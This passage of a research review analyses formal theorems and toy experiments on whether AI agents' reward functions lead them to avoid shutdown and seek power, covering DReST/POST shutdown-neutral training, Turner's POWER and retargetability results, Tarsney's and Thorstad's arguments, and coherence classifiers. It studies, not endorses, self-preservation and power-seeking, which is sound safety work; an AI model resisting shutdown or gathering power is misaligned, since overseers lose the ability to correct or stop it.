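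The agent will even extend its life when that is a by-product of doing better work. In one of the follow-up's control tests, influencing shutdown improved the score for at least one trajectory length and lowered it for none. The DReST models influenced shutdown in 95% to 100% of their answers, as expected under the theory. An agent can therefore pursue some convergent instrumental goals without pursuing others, and a single division between agentic and non-agentic preferences would wrongly predict this agent's behavior for at least one of those goals.

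Thorstad objects that the safety requires a large loss of performance. In the main gridworld, an ordinary agent collects a coin worth 3 every time, while a perfect DReST agent averages 2.5. If the coin on the long route were worth 100, the averages would be 100 and 51, yet the measure of usefulness would show no loss because it compares the agent only with others that chose the same length. Thornley and colleagues chose that measure because rewarding total coins would teach the agent to prefer long trajectories. They argue that neutral agents can still be useful in ordinary work, where the agent can't choose its length. The follow-up leaves testing this claim to future work.

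As a definition of non-agentic preferences, POST does well on several of the tests. It refers to choices rather than rewards, so rewriting a reward function can't affect it. It is close to circular for self-preservation, since it starts by removing preferences about when shutdown happens. But inferring that the agent won't resist shutdown requires further conditions that could be false, as the language-model results illustrate. POST also requires someone to specify what counts as shutdown, because "off" is a state like any other in an MDP, and nothing in the model distinguishes it from A.

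POST is also relevant to Skalse's question of whether a reward function that produces instrumental goals can be translated into one that doesn't. DReST comes close, because it can multiply any task reward by a factor that depends on length. But that factor also depends on counts from earlier games that the agent can't observe, so the result is not a reward function in the MDP sense. It couldn't be one, because a POST agent has to randomise, and an MDP always has an optimal policy that doesn't.

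## What theorems say about which preferences produce instrumental goals

Most theorems about power-seeking start with an environment and describe how many of an agent's possible preferences would lead it to stay switched on, keep its options open or gather resources there. The definitions so far, by contrast, pick out a feature of a preference, such as sparsity or a long horizon, and are used to test whether instrumental goals follow from it.

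### Indifference to part of the world

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published an early formal model of this kind in 2016. Christian Tarsney describes its set-up in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* The agent divides its resources among the separate regions that make up its environment. Fixed rules determine how each region changes and how the allocation at one step generates the resources for the next. The model suits a common worry that an AI might use up things it has nothing against because it needs the material elsewhere.

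A simplified example, which isn't from the paper, shows the reasoning. An agent cares only about region 1, and every unit of resources it uses there makes region 1 better. Region 2 holds 10 units, and extracting them uses up 3 units of the agent's own stock. Extracting them therefore gives the agent 7 more units to use in region 1. It doesn't care what happens to region 2, so it has no reason not to extract them.

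Three things could protect region 2. Extraction could use up more than 10 units. The agent could value an intact region 2 more than 7 extra units in region 1. Or region 1 could already be as good as possible, so that more resources add nothing. The first depends on the environment and the other two on the preference, but the last protection is fragile, as Bostrom's example of an agent with 32 paperclips shows.

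### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved more general results for MDPs with finitely many states. They attach rewards to states rather than transitions, and define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. An agent's ability to achieve one goal, given by a reward function R, is the best return it can get from its current state s, written V\*(s, γ). Averaging over reward functions gives

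POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over R of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

In the shutdown example, suppose each state's reward is an independent, uniform random number between 0 and 1. An agent in "off" receives the same reward forever, so the POWER of "off" is the average value of one such number, 1/2. An agent in the hub can choose the best of A, B and C, so the POWER of the hub is the average value of the highest of three, 3/4. The discount factor cancels in both cases.

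Empowerment, which Kapelko uses, also ranks the hub above "off". Turner and colleagues prefer POWER because empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of how many steps to look ahead. Empowerment can also give two states the same score when only one of them lets the agent control an earlier and a later outcome independently.

POWER depends on which reward functions go into the average. If the only one gives a reward of 1 in "off" and 0 elsewhere, "off" has a POWER of 1 and the hub has a POWER of 0. Claiming that the hub has more POWER for most reward functions therefore requires a way of counting them.

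### Counting by permutation

Turner and colleagues take a reward function and consider every way of rearranging its values among the states. They call the resulting set of reward functions an orbit. A claim holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, it is true for at least as many members as its opposite is. Members for which neither is true don't count.

Their proofs use a swap that turns every exception into a supporting case. For example, an agent that cares only about its average reward in the long run will switch itself off if "off" has a higher reward than A, B or C. If we swap the rewards of "off" and A, the agent goes to A instead. Two different exceptions can't become the same reward function after the swap, so there are at least as many supporting cases as exceptions.

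For such agents, the result requires only that the environment have at least two states in which the agent can stay forever. For any one of those states, most reward functions make it optimal to end up elsewhere. Modellers usually represent shutdown as a state the agent can never leave, so these agents tend to avoid it.

The corresponding result for agents that discount the future requires a stricter symmetry. The futures that begin with one action must include a relabelled copy, with the same timing, of every future that begins with the other action. The shutdown example fails this condition because the agent reaches A one step later than it would reach "off". Turner and colleagues describe this kind of symmetry as hard to achieve.

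Without the symmetry, the conclusion can be false. Suppose the six states have rewards of 0, −1, −10, −100, −1,000 and −10,000 in some order, and γ = 0.5. The agent then stays on if the reward in "off" is lower than the average of the hub's reward and the best reward among A, B and C. Each penalty is at least ten times the next smaller one, so the worse of those two rewards largely determines their average. The agent therefore stays on only if "off" is worse than both, which is true of 324 of the 720 possible orders (45%). In the other 55%, it switches itself off. If it maximized only its long-run average reward, it would stay on in 75% of the orders. This calculation is not from the paper.

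Seeking more POWER is also not always optimal. In one example, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3. With random rewards, the second action is optimal twice as often as the first. The first state gives access to more final states, but going there is a detour for most reward functions.

### Sparse and dense rewards in the same theorem

A reward function's orbit is the set of functions produced by reassigning its rewards to different states. Reassignment doesn't change how many states have zero reward, so all the functions in an orbit are equally sparse. For example, if a function gives a reward of 1 in a single state and 0 elsewhere, so does every other function in its orbit. Turner and colleagues' guarantee applies to every orbit, sparse or dense. They don't discuss sparsity, but it follows from their definitions that the theorem alone cannot distinguish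 sparse rewards from dense ones.

The two kinds could still behave differently, because the guarantee is only a minimum. The share of reward functions that favour staying on could be higher in sparse orbits than in dense ones. Finding out requires counting those reward functions in particular environments, as in the earlier shutdown example.

Such shares also fail the invariance test. In the shutdown example at γ = 0.5, suppose one reward function gives 1 in the hub and another gives 1 in each of A, B and C. From the start, a single reward of 1 in the hub is worth 0.5, and so is a reward of 1 per step forever, beginning one step after the hub. The two functions therefore give every policy the same return and encode the same preferences.

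Their orbits are different, though. The first function has six permutations, and the agent stays on under four of them, switches off under one and is indifferent under one. The second has 20, and the agent stays on under ten, switches off under seven and is indifferent under three. The share of this preference's permutations that lead to shutdown-avoidance is therefore two-thirds or half, depending on how the reward is written. The answer to Skalse's question about what fraction of all reward functions are agentic similarly depends on how one counts them.

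### Agents that don't maximise

Trained systems rarely find optimal policies, so a theorem limited to optimal agents would be of little practical use. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replace optimality with a condition they call retargetability. They consider any procedure that takes a setting θ, such as a reward function, and chooses between two sets of outcomes, X and Y, with certain probabilities. The procedure is n-retargetable from X to Y if there are n permutations that meet three conditions:

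- Each permutation turns every setting that favours X into one that favours Y.
- The permuted settings are among those under consideration.
- Different permutations never produce the same setting.

If so, every orbit contains at least n times as many settings that favour Y as settings that favour X.

For an agent that compares only the permanent states in the shutdown example, three such permutations swap the value of "off" with that of A, B or C. At least three times as many settings therefore favour staying on as favour shutting down. This strengthens the original result, which guaranteed only at least as many supporting cases as exceptions.

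Turner and Tadepalli show that the condition holds for any procedure determined by the expected utilities of outcomes, given enough options on one side. This includes picking the outcome with the lowest utility. The condition also holds for an agent that ignores θ and picks a final state at random, which ends up in A, B or C three times out of four. Such an agent doesn't stay on as a means to anything. The theorem is about where agents end up, so on its own it is not evidence that they reason from ends to means.

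It matters more whether the settings assign value to actions or to outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the first move in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has five possible actions. If rewards attach to the first action, at least four times as many reward functions favour some action other than "down" as favour "down". If every action except "down" would kill the player, agents rewarded for actions would tend to die, whereas agents rewarded for where they end up would tend to choose "down" and live. So the same method of counting gives opposite results for act preferences and outcome preferences. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying, but also less useful in practice.

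Retargetability also requires competence. DQN, a standard learning algorithm, never learns to leave the first room of the game, so no change to the reward can make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli contrast it with an algorithm that can get the key in the first room but can also explore three more rooms and find a sword there. Suppose both items give positive reward, with a larger reward for the key. The agent may then stay in the first room, but swapping the two rewards makes it leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better learning algorithms will generally be more retargetable, which would make these tendencies stronger as AI improves.

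### Rewards built from a few features

Counting all permutations treats every assignment of rewards to states as a reward function someone might use. Developers reward things they can measure, such as points scored or items collected, and most permutations of such a reward would make no sense. Turner later adapted the argument to rewards that depend on a few features of each state, permuting the weights of the features rather than the rewards of individual states.

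We can add two features, iron and coal, to the shutdown example. The agent has one unit of iron in A, one unit of coal in B, one of each in C, and nothing in "off". Its reward is a weighted sum of the iron and coal it has, and it cares only about its long-run average reward.

| Weights on iron and coal | What the agent does | After swapping the weights |
|---|---|---|
| At least one positive | stays on | stays on |
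| Both zero | is indifferent | is indifferent |
| One zero, one negative | is indifferent between "off" and the state with only the zero-weight resource | the same, with the other resource |
| Both negative | switches off | switches off |

If both weights are negative, no swap makes the agent stay on. The general theorem doesn't apply, because swapping iron and coal can't turn a state with neither into a state with one or both.

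Turner describes a similar pattern for an agent trained on a strategy game, with a reward that gives a weight to each resource it holds at the end. If all the weights are negative, the agent learns to throw its resources away, after which it is indifferent to losing. If any weight is positive, it learns to gather that resource and therefore to survive.

This comes close to the kind of answer Skalse asked for. In these environments, a reward function leads to shutdown-avoidance if it gives positive weight to something the agent can have only while it is running. The number of non-zero weights doesn't matter, since an agent with weights of 1 and 0 stays on, as does one with weights of 1 and 2. But the result depends on the environment as well as the reward function. If "off" came with a large enough store of both iron and coal, an agent with positive weights would switch itself off.

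The choice of features can also weaken the tendency. An agent might have a thousand possible futures if it stays on and only one if it switches off. If its reward depends only on whether it is on or off, the thousand futures count as one, and the ratio falls from 1,000:1 to 1:1.

### Preferences over outcomes and histories

We can avoid the problem of one preference being written in two ways by permuting the preferences themselves. If an agent's ranking of all lotteries over a fixed list of outcomes satisfies the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, then a utility function represents that ranking and is unique except for positive scaling and the addition of a constant. Turner shows that swapping two outcomes in the ranking has the same effect as swapping their utilities. The proportions in the theorems are therefore the same for coherent preferences as for utility functions.

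But someone still has to decide what counts as an outcome, and this choice can determine the result. Suppose an agent first chooses whether to switch off. If it stays on, it makes ten further choices with three options each, and each option produces a different observation. If it switches off, it can still press three buttons ten times, but they do nothing and the screen stays blank. The table gives the number of futures that can be assigned different utilities, and the probability that the best one involves staying on if their utilities are independent draws from the same continuous distribution.

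| What utility depends on | Futures after switching off | Futures after staying on | Probability that staying on is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions and observations | 59,049 | 59,049 | 0.5 |
| All observations | 1 | 59,049 | over 0.9999 |
| The last observation | 1 | 3 | 0.75 |

The figures come from this example, but they follow a pattern that Turner describes. He says instrumental convergence is absent for utilities over histories of actions and observations, strong for utilities over histories of observations alone, and moderate for rewards attached to states. When utility depends on actions as well as observations, every history that begins with switching off can be paired with one that begins with staying on, so neither choice has an advantage.

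That pairing includes button presses after shutdown. MDPs allow this because every state has actions, but a machine without power doesn't choose anything. If histories stop recording actions at shutdown, only one future follows shutdown, and the first row matches the second.

Even if we accept the pairing, the result doesn't identify a class of non-agentic preferences. The class of utility functions over histories of actions and observations includes the one held by an agent that wants to end up in A and avoids shutdown for that reason. It also includes, for every possible way of behaving, a function that assigns 1 to the histories this behaviour produces and 0 to all others. The symmetry means only that we can't predict an agent's behaviour just from knowing that its preferences belong to this class.

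### Different preferences, different kinds of power

Tarsney's agents face finite decision trees and maximise expected utility over final outcomes, not rewards. One position gives more power than another if it offers a wider range of lotteries, and he defines "wider range" in four ways. The last column uses his three grades of convergence, described earlier.

| Relation | Position X gives more power than Y if | Convergent |
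|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y does, and others | strictly |
| Interiority | every lottery in Y lies strictly inside the range that X offers | absolutely |
| Permuted inclusion | X offers every lottery in a relabelled copy of Y, and others | only weakly |
| Permuted interiority | a relabelled copy of Y lies strictly inside the range that X offers | strictly |

The second row comes closest to a universal claim. If X expands on Y in every direction, every agent that isn't completely indifferent between outcomes prefers X, and so has the instrumental goal of reaching it. This is because X contains a lottery slightly better than the best one in Y, with some probability moved from a worse outcome to a better one. Such an agent would also accept a small enough risk to reach X.

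Tarsney suggests that survival usually meets this condition. Destroying an agent results in one particular lottery over outcomes, and the agent could get roughly the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing. This argument is weaker if being off is itself one of the outcomes, as in the shutdown example. Being off for certain is then an extreme point of the range, never strictly inside it, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that wants to be off. Tarsney also recognises that an agent with a strong enough aversion to seeking power would be an exception.

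Many real options involve trade-offs that none of the four relations can rank. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions can be convergent without further assumptions about the agent's goals. His proof compares two positions, each with n possible outcomes:

- In the first, the agent can rule out one outcome, and the rest are equally likely.
- In the second, it can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others.

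With n = 10, an agent that assigns utility 0 to one outcome and 1 to the rest, which Tarsney calls easy to please, gets an expected utility of 1 in the first position and 11/12 in the second. It prefers the first position because it is certain to avoid the bad outcome there. An agent that assigns utility 1 to one outcome and 0 to the rest, which Tarsney calls hard to please, gets 1/9 in the first position and 1/4 in the second, so it prefers the second, where it has a better chance of getting the one outcome it values.

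Tarsney doesn't discuss how this bears on Skalse's suggestion. Subtracting 1 from every utility of the first agent leaves its preferences unchanged and gives it a single −1, while the second agent has a single +1. Their utility functions are equally sparse, yet the agents choose opposite positions. Both have instrumental goals, but they want different kinds of power, so even a correct test for agentic preferences might not predict what an agent will try to gain.

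### Objections to the predictions

Philosophers dispute how much these theorems can predict about real AI systems. Gallow objects that some definitions of power make its instrumental value trivial. For example, if power means being able to pursue your ends without giving anything up, it is obviously useful. Tarsney accepts that his first two results are elementary but argues that they are still informative, because they imply that an agent may take risks to gain power and they cover survival and free information as special cases.

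In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for catastrophic risk requires a much stronger claim than that power is useful: agents must be likely to seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeed. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and about fairness. An agent can likewise have a use for power and refuse to seek it because doing so would be wrong. He also objects that a tendency to avoid shutdown does not show that agents will try to disempower anyone, and only makes those that do harder to stop.

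Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, the step from avoiding shutdown to taking resources at others' expense. The missing proof matters less for Skalse's question, because avoiding shutdown is already one of the instrumental goals that a definition of agentic preferences should predict. But Thorstad's bank example is another reason to measure agentic preferences on a scale, such as how much an agent would give up for power.

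Gallow also doubts that keeping options open would lead an agent to disempower people. According to Thorstad, Gallow argues that disempowering people could close off options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. Tarsney agrees that power isn't always rivalrous. If several people order a pizza together and each would go along with whatever the others suggest, they all have complete power over the toppings. But when people want different things and won't give way, one person has the power to get an outcome only if the others can't prevent it.

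Tarsney therefore expects his results to be most predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Most agents would find such power attractive unless they had to give up a great deal to get it or their prospects without it were already very good. His theorems may predict little in a world where many actors check one another and seeking power closes off good options.

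#### Dreamland

Thorstad also objects to how the argument counts states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as one in which the agent counts sheep. The agent can move between these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, the permutation argument implies that most reward functions favour entering it. For example, if ten such states replace "off" in the shutdown example and every state has a different reward, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward enters Dreamland in 10 out of 13 cases.

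Thorstad argues that if the prediction is right, developers can make shutdown attractive by adding dream states; but if it is wrong because a sensible agent would value all those states about equally, then the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour, and the original argument for shutdown-avoidance fails too.

Turner's work on features partly answers this objection. If the agent's reward depends only on features that all the dream states share, those states count as one outcome, however many there are. The argument for avoiding shutdown can then still hold if staying on gives the agent access to more combinations of features. But the prediction then depends on what the agent values, which supports Thorstad's broader point that an argument from power-seeking needs substantive assumptions about the agents.

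#### Whether the permutations could have happened

Thorstad also argues that we can learn little about an agent by permuting its values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers gives the values of someone who would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding crimes to the options means more permutations favour crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit one. Similarly, an AI that learned to accept shutdown need not have been lucky to learn it.

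Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some permutations may be more likely than others and that developers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may still be hard to find one without harmful incentives. The theorem about retargetable procedures addresses Thorstad's objection more directly, because it requires the permuted settings to be among those under consideration. If a researcher considers only rewards that developers might plausibly use, the theorem applies only if the relevant permutations stay within that set. The force of the objection then depends on which goals training could produce, which is an empirical question.

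Krakovna and Kramár's theorem about trained agents requires fewer permutations, since it swaps only the rewards of the shutdown state and one recurrent state. Using it to predict a trained agent's behavior still requires a reason to think that training is about as likely to produce the swapped reward as the original. This is most plausible if the agent visited neither state in training, because the training rewards then give no direct evidence about which state it should value more. It is much less plausible if developers trained the agent extensively on shutdown requests.

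#### Reward functions and goals

The theorems usually treat the reward function as the agent's goal, but Turner later rejected this as a description of trained systems. He argues that reward changes a network during training without necessarily becoming something the network tries to obtain. Turner and Tadepalli warn in a footnote that they use "reward function" loosely for this reason. In an exchange with Richard Ngo, Turner also withdrew his earlier defence of studying optimal policies. He still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that plan using an internal utility function, but not about the optimal policies for a reward function.

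This leaves the proofs intact but weakens their predictions about trained systems. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that the proofs might still apply to such systems if different reward functions train different internal goals into an agent. The training process as a whole could then be retargetable even if the agent never tries to maximise reward. The relevant permutations would be of the rewards used in training, and one would have to check that changing those rewards changes the outcomes the trained agent pursues.

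## Experiments in small simulated environments

The permutation theorems give only a minimum for the share of reward functions that favour staying on. In a small environment, a computer can estimate the share itself by drawing thousands of random reward functions, finding an optimal policy for each and recording what those policies do. Two sets of experiments come close to this, although neither records how often an agent avoids shutdown.

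### Telling optimal policies from random ones

In *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024) tried to measure how "coherent" a policy is, meaning how much it looks like the pursuit of some goal. Every policy is optimal for some reward function, so finding such a function doesn't show that the policy is coherent. They therefore considered how often a given policy turns up as the optimal one when reward functions are chosen at random.

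This requires two ways of picking a policy. Uniform policy sampling chooses a random action in every state. Uniform reward sampling gives every transition an independent random reward between −1 and 1, then picks a policy that is optimal for those rewards. The coherence of a policy π is the ratio

C(π) = P(π | uniform reward sampling) / P(π | uniform policy sampling).

The shutdown example has six deterministic policies, one for each combination of first move and choice in the hub. Uniform policy sampling picks each with probability 1/6. If the random rewards attach to states and γ = 0.9, the agent stays on for 72.5% of reward functions, as calculated earlier. Each of the three policies that stay on therefore has a probability of about 0.242 and a coherence of 1.45, while each of the three that switch off has a coherence of 0.55.

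Larger environments have too many policies to count this way. With ten states and four actions, there are 4¹⁰ (about a million) policies, and most never appear in a sample. Xu, Ngo and Soto therefore trained a classifier on equal numbers of policies from the two methods. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from random rewards, Bayes' theorem implies that the policy's coherence is C = p/(1 − p). A policy with p = 0.5 has a coherence of 1, and one with p = 0.8 has a coherence of 4.

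A third method, uniform sparsity sampling, uses Skalse's idea. It picks a random number k between 1 and the number of transitions, gives random rewards to k transitions and zero to the rest, and then takes an optimal policy. Xu, Ngo and Soto regard sparse reward functions as simpler because they have fewer rewards to specify.

The main experiment used 10,000 random deterministic environments with ten states, four actions and γ = 0.9. Every state had at least one self-loop, an action that left the agent where it was. Half of the environments were paired with optimal policies for rewards drawn by uniform sparsity sampling, and the other half with random policies. The classifiers, a logistic regression and a small neural network, received either the policy itself or features computed from it, but not the rewards.

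The number of states in which the policy takes a self-loop was the best predictor. The number of outgoing options in the states the policy visits was second, and the distance the agent travels before it enters a loop was third. Optimal policies had fewer self-loops and more outgoing options than random ones. Combining features raised accuracy by only about 0.01 to 0.04, and the neural network did no better than the logistic regression. Dense rewards from uniform reward sampling gave roughly similar results.

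Xu, Ngo and Soto take this as some evidence that their measure is related to power-seeking, because work by Turner and colleagues links power to keeping options open. But the top feature has a more mundane explanation. A random policy stands still in at least a quarter of the states on average, because at least one action in four is a self-loop, while an optimal policy stands still only where no better loop is worth moving to. Any agent that can find its way to a reward will show this difference, however it would respond to shutdown.

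The best predictor, the number of self-loops in a policy, would be useless in the shutdown example. Every policy has four, because the agent stays forever in "off", A, B or C once it gets there. The second-best predictor does better because the hub has three outgoing options, while "off" leads only to itself.

The experiment also used only one discount factor. Xu, Ngo and Soto acknowledge that a different one could change the results, and the extreme case of γ = 0 confirms this. Only the next reward counts in that case, and every action is equally likely to have the highest next reward. Uniform reward sampling therefore produces all policies equally often, which gives every policy a coherence of 1.

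### Whether sparsity made the difference

The main experiment compares optimal policies with random ones, so it doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity. Its "sparse" rewards are also not very sparse, since on average about half of the 40 transitions have a reward, and only one reward function in ten rewards four or fewer.

Xu, Ngo and Soto tried the direct comparison by training classifiers to distinguish policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense ones, but the classifiers failed. They found this a little surprising, since classifiers could distinguish each group from random policies. But they also report that the two sampling methods gave approximately equal results in these environments. The ratio of two nearly equal probabilities is close to 1 for every policy, so there was probably little difference for a classifier to detect.

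They also tried environments in which each action leads to a random mixture of next states. They drew 10,000 reward functions, and the most common optimal policy occurred between one and three times. Greater sparsity didn't make the distribution less even. If these environments also had about a million possible policies, the sample was too small to show much, because even a uniform distribution would usually produce some policy twice. Still, the result suggests that what optimal policies have in common depends on the environment having some structure.

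In the comments on *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, John Wentworth raised a different objection, that almost any behaviour is consistent with some set of values if every step can have its own payoff. He proposed checking whether a policy makes sense if all its value comes from a goal much later, with no payoffs along the way. An agent fails this check if it moves from A to B when it could stay in A, and from B to A when it could stay in B, because each state would have to be worth more than the other. A reply suggested giving rewards only in terminal states, where a task ends. Sparsity would then depend on whether rewards come only at the end, rather than on how many there are.

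The follow-up post, *Measuring Coherence and Goal-Directedness in RL Policies*, adopted that suggestion using Taxi, a standard test environment in which a taxi collects a passenger and drives to a destination. Fifty agents learned from random rewards in terminal states only, and fifty from random rewards everywhere. The best classifiers distinguished the two groups' policies with a test loss below 0.2, compared with about 0.69 for guessing.

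*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) repeated this with rewards in a random 1% of states, about five of Taxi's 500, and the classifiers again succeeded. So a large enough difference in reward sparsity does have a detectable effect on behaviour. But the two studies disagree about agents trained on Taxi's own reward function, which is fairly sparse, with a large reward for a successful delivery and small penalties along the way. In the follow-up post, these agents looked like sparse-reward agents for roughly the first 10,000 episodes, after which their scores declined. In the later paper, they looked like dense-reward agents however long they trained, beyond a trivial minimum.

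Xu and Rivera conclude from their own checks that the classifiers were probably detecting how often a policy stays in the same state. They first altered 70 to 80 actions in each policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops. This should have made the policies less coherent, but the scores hardly changed. They then changed every action in a way that kept the taxi standing still wherever it had stood still before, and the scores again stayed the same.

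Standing still, the main experiment's best feature, had the opposite meaning in Taxi. It was a sign of a random policy in the ten-state environments, but apparently a sign of sparse rewards in Taxi. There, removing states where the agent stands still made a policy look more like the product of dense rewards. Xu and Rivera's explanation is that an agent with a few randomly placed rewards can collect the same one repeatedly, while a delivery is rewarded only once. If standing still indicates a lack of power-seeking, the sparse-reward agents in Taxi were the less power-seeking group.

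Training could also explain part of the difference. An agent that rarely finds its few rewards has little reason to choose one action over another in most states, so a classifier might recognise incomplete learning. Xu and Rivera tried to reduce this risk by including policies improved through a search over future moves. They call these experiments inconclusive and put them in an appendix to their paper, which they presented as a poster at a NeurIPS workshop.

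A cleaner design changes the reward and almost nothing else in the environment. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) does this in a gridworld by widening the goal from one square to two, three and four. It scores how strongly an optimal policy's behaviour indicates that it is pursuing the true reward. This score fell as the goal became easier to reach, so behaviour is more informative about a narrow goal. But the agent heads for the nearest goal square in every version, and the score doesn't measure whether it would protect its ability to get there.

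### Agency scores for chains and grids

The second set of results comes from Skalse's former mentee. *Implementation*, a page of unreviewed notes and code output, scores seven hand-made MDPs, four chains and three grids. The composite score combines several measures, including empowerment, which depends only on the environment, and "clarity", which is meant to capture how informative a reward function is in its STARC standard form. The notes also contain a second composite with different results.

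| Environment and reward | Composite | Empowerment | Clarity | Second composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, single goal | 0.6025 | 0.7408 | 0.4505 | 0.5208 |
| Grid, cliff | 0.5818 | 0.7408 | 0.9493 | 0.4773 |
| Grid, local rewards | 0.5730 | 0.7408 | 0.9299 | 0.4970 |
| Chain, dense rewards | 0.5308 | 0.5000 | 0.9284 | 0.4493 |
| Chain, progress rewards | 0.5216 | 0.5000 | 0.5315 | 0.4020 |
| Chain, lottery | 0.4890 | 0.5000 | 0.4568 | 0.4100 |
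| Chain, reward only at the end | 0.4887 | 0.5000 | 0.4251 | 0.4100 |

The sparse reward scores highest among the grids but lowest among the chains, which is not what we would expect if sparse rewards were more agentic in general. Replacing local rewards with a single goal raises the grid's score by 0.03, and replacing dense rewards with a single reward at the end lowers the chain's score by 0.04. With only one example of each, neither difference is strong evidence.

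All the grids score higher than all the chains. The mentee attributes this to empowerment, which is the same for every reward function in a group and higher in grids, where the agent has four actions rather than two. But the second composite also puts every grid above every chain, and empowerment isn't among the measures listed with it, so some other difference between the environments may be involved. Whatever the cause, the results are hard to reconcile with the mentee's answer in *Joar questions* that agenticity is completely independent of the environment.

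The composite is also a poor test of Skalse's suggestion because its clarity measure raises the score when feedback is frequent, which puts sparse rewards at a disadvantage by construction. The mentee describes sparse rewards as a weak or noisy signal, because most states give no feedback, and attributes the dense chain's higher rank partly to its clearer signal. The composite does not test the mentee's own theory either, since the notes report no distance from the ideal agentic function in *Metric of agency*.

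The mentee also generated random MDPs with five or ten states, 50 for each combination of size and reward distribution, to find out whether rewards or transitions matter more. The table gives the share of variance in the results due to differences between transition functions.

| Reward distribution | Five states | Ten states |
|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli (two possible values) | 0.387 | 0.057 |
| Gaussian | 0.667 | 0.158 |
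| Uniform | 0.169 | 0.134 |

Rewards account for more of the variance than transitions do in five of the six cases. This is consistent with the comparison of chains and grids, because a factor's share of the variance depends on how much each factor varies in the sample. Random transition functions tend to resemble one another, especially in larger environments, and a chain differs from a grid far more than two random MDPs differ from each other. Transitions would account for a larger share in a sample that mixed chains and grids. The total variance is also small, with a standard deviation of at most about 0.04.

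### A direct test

An experiment to answer Skalse's question would include a shutdown state and count the policies that avoid it, varying sparsity, horizon and environment separately so that their effects could be distinguished. No published study appears to have done this, and the following design is a suggestion.

The program varies sparsity by drawing a full set of random rewards and setting all but k of them to zero, so the sparse and dense versions use the same random draws. Positive rewards and penalties need separate runs. The program varies the horizon by solving each case at several discount factors. It varies the environment by changing how many outcomes the agent can reach if it stays on, how many states count as shutdown, and how often actions go wrong.

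The shutdown example can be worked out with arithmetic instead of a simulation. The table shows the probability that the agent stays on when there are one, three or ten outcomes behind the hub. The rewards have the same distributions as in the earlier calculation, and an indifferent agent counts as staying on with probability one half.

| Outcomes behind the hub | Dense, γ = 0.5 | Dense, γ = 0.9 | One reward | One penalty |
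|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

All three factors matter, and they interact. Suppose the single reward is equally likely to be positive or negative, as in uniform sparsity sampling. With three outcomes, the agent stays on with probability 0.65 at any discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With dense rewards the probability is 0.5 + γ/4, which passes 0.65 at γ = 0.6. Sparsity therefore makes shutdown-avoidance more common when γ is below 0.6 and less common when it is above. Researchers who tested only γ = 0.9 would conclude that sparse rewards are less agentic, but they would conclude the opposite if they tested only γ = 0.5.

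The program should apply the sealed-hub check to each case of avoidance, because counting cases doesn't show whether the avoidance is instrumental. It should also record how much return the agent would give up to stay on, as a share of the gap in return between its best and worst policies, so that rescaling the rewards doesn't change the result.

Invariance also limits what "dense" can mean in such a test. In the shutdown example with three outcomes, every preference has an equivalent reward function with at most three non-zero state rewards. We can subtract a constant so that one of the four futures is worth zero, then reward only the other three. A function with five random rewards therefore doesn't express a denser preference than one with three. The program should group its results by the number of non-zero rewards in the sparsest equivalent function, not by the number it drew.

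The sample of environments has to be large. If the true probability of staying on is about 0.7, a sample of 50 has a standard error of about 0.065, which would hide most of the differences in the table. With 10,000 environments, as in the coherence study, the standard error is about 0.005.

Optimal policies show what a reward function gives an agent reason to do. A second stage could train agents on the same rewards, perhaps in gridworlds like those of Thornley and colleagues, where pressing a button delays shutdown. The experiment would also need to measure each agent's regret, since an agent that never finds its one distant reward may ignore the button only because it has learned nothing.

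## Which kind of reward the learning methods produce

Simulations can use random reward functions, but in practice developers write some by hand, infer others from people's behaviour or judgements, and sometimes use a program to check a system's answers. Skalse asked whether common learning methods tend to produce agentic or non-agentic rewards, and under what assumptions. Even without an agreed definition, we can ask whether a learned reward is sparse or dense, and whether it makes staying switched on a means or an end, and the answers often depend more on the method than on the data.

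### Rewards inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour of an expert, such as a person driving a car, and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour is optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell derived three algorithms for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). For rewards attached to states, they proved that a policy is optimal exactly when every alternative action a satisfies

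(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the rewards of all states, P holds the transition probabilities under the expert's policy, and Pₐ holds those under action a. (I − γP)⁻¹R gives the return from each state when the agent follows the policy. The condition therefore means that departing from the policy for one step never leads, on average, to a state with a higher return than following it would.

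A reward of zero everywhere always meets this condition, as The Gradient's 2018 introduction *Learning from humans* points out. Ng and Russell therefore added two criteria for choosing among the rewards that fit. The first favours rewards under which the expert's action beats the next best one by a wide margin, with a cap on the size of the rewards so that the margin can't grow without limit. The second is a penalty of λ times the L1 norm of the rewards, which favours rewards that are non-zero in only a few states.

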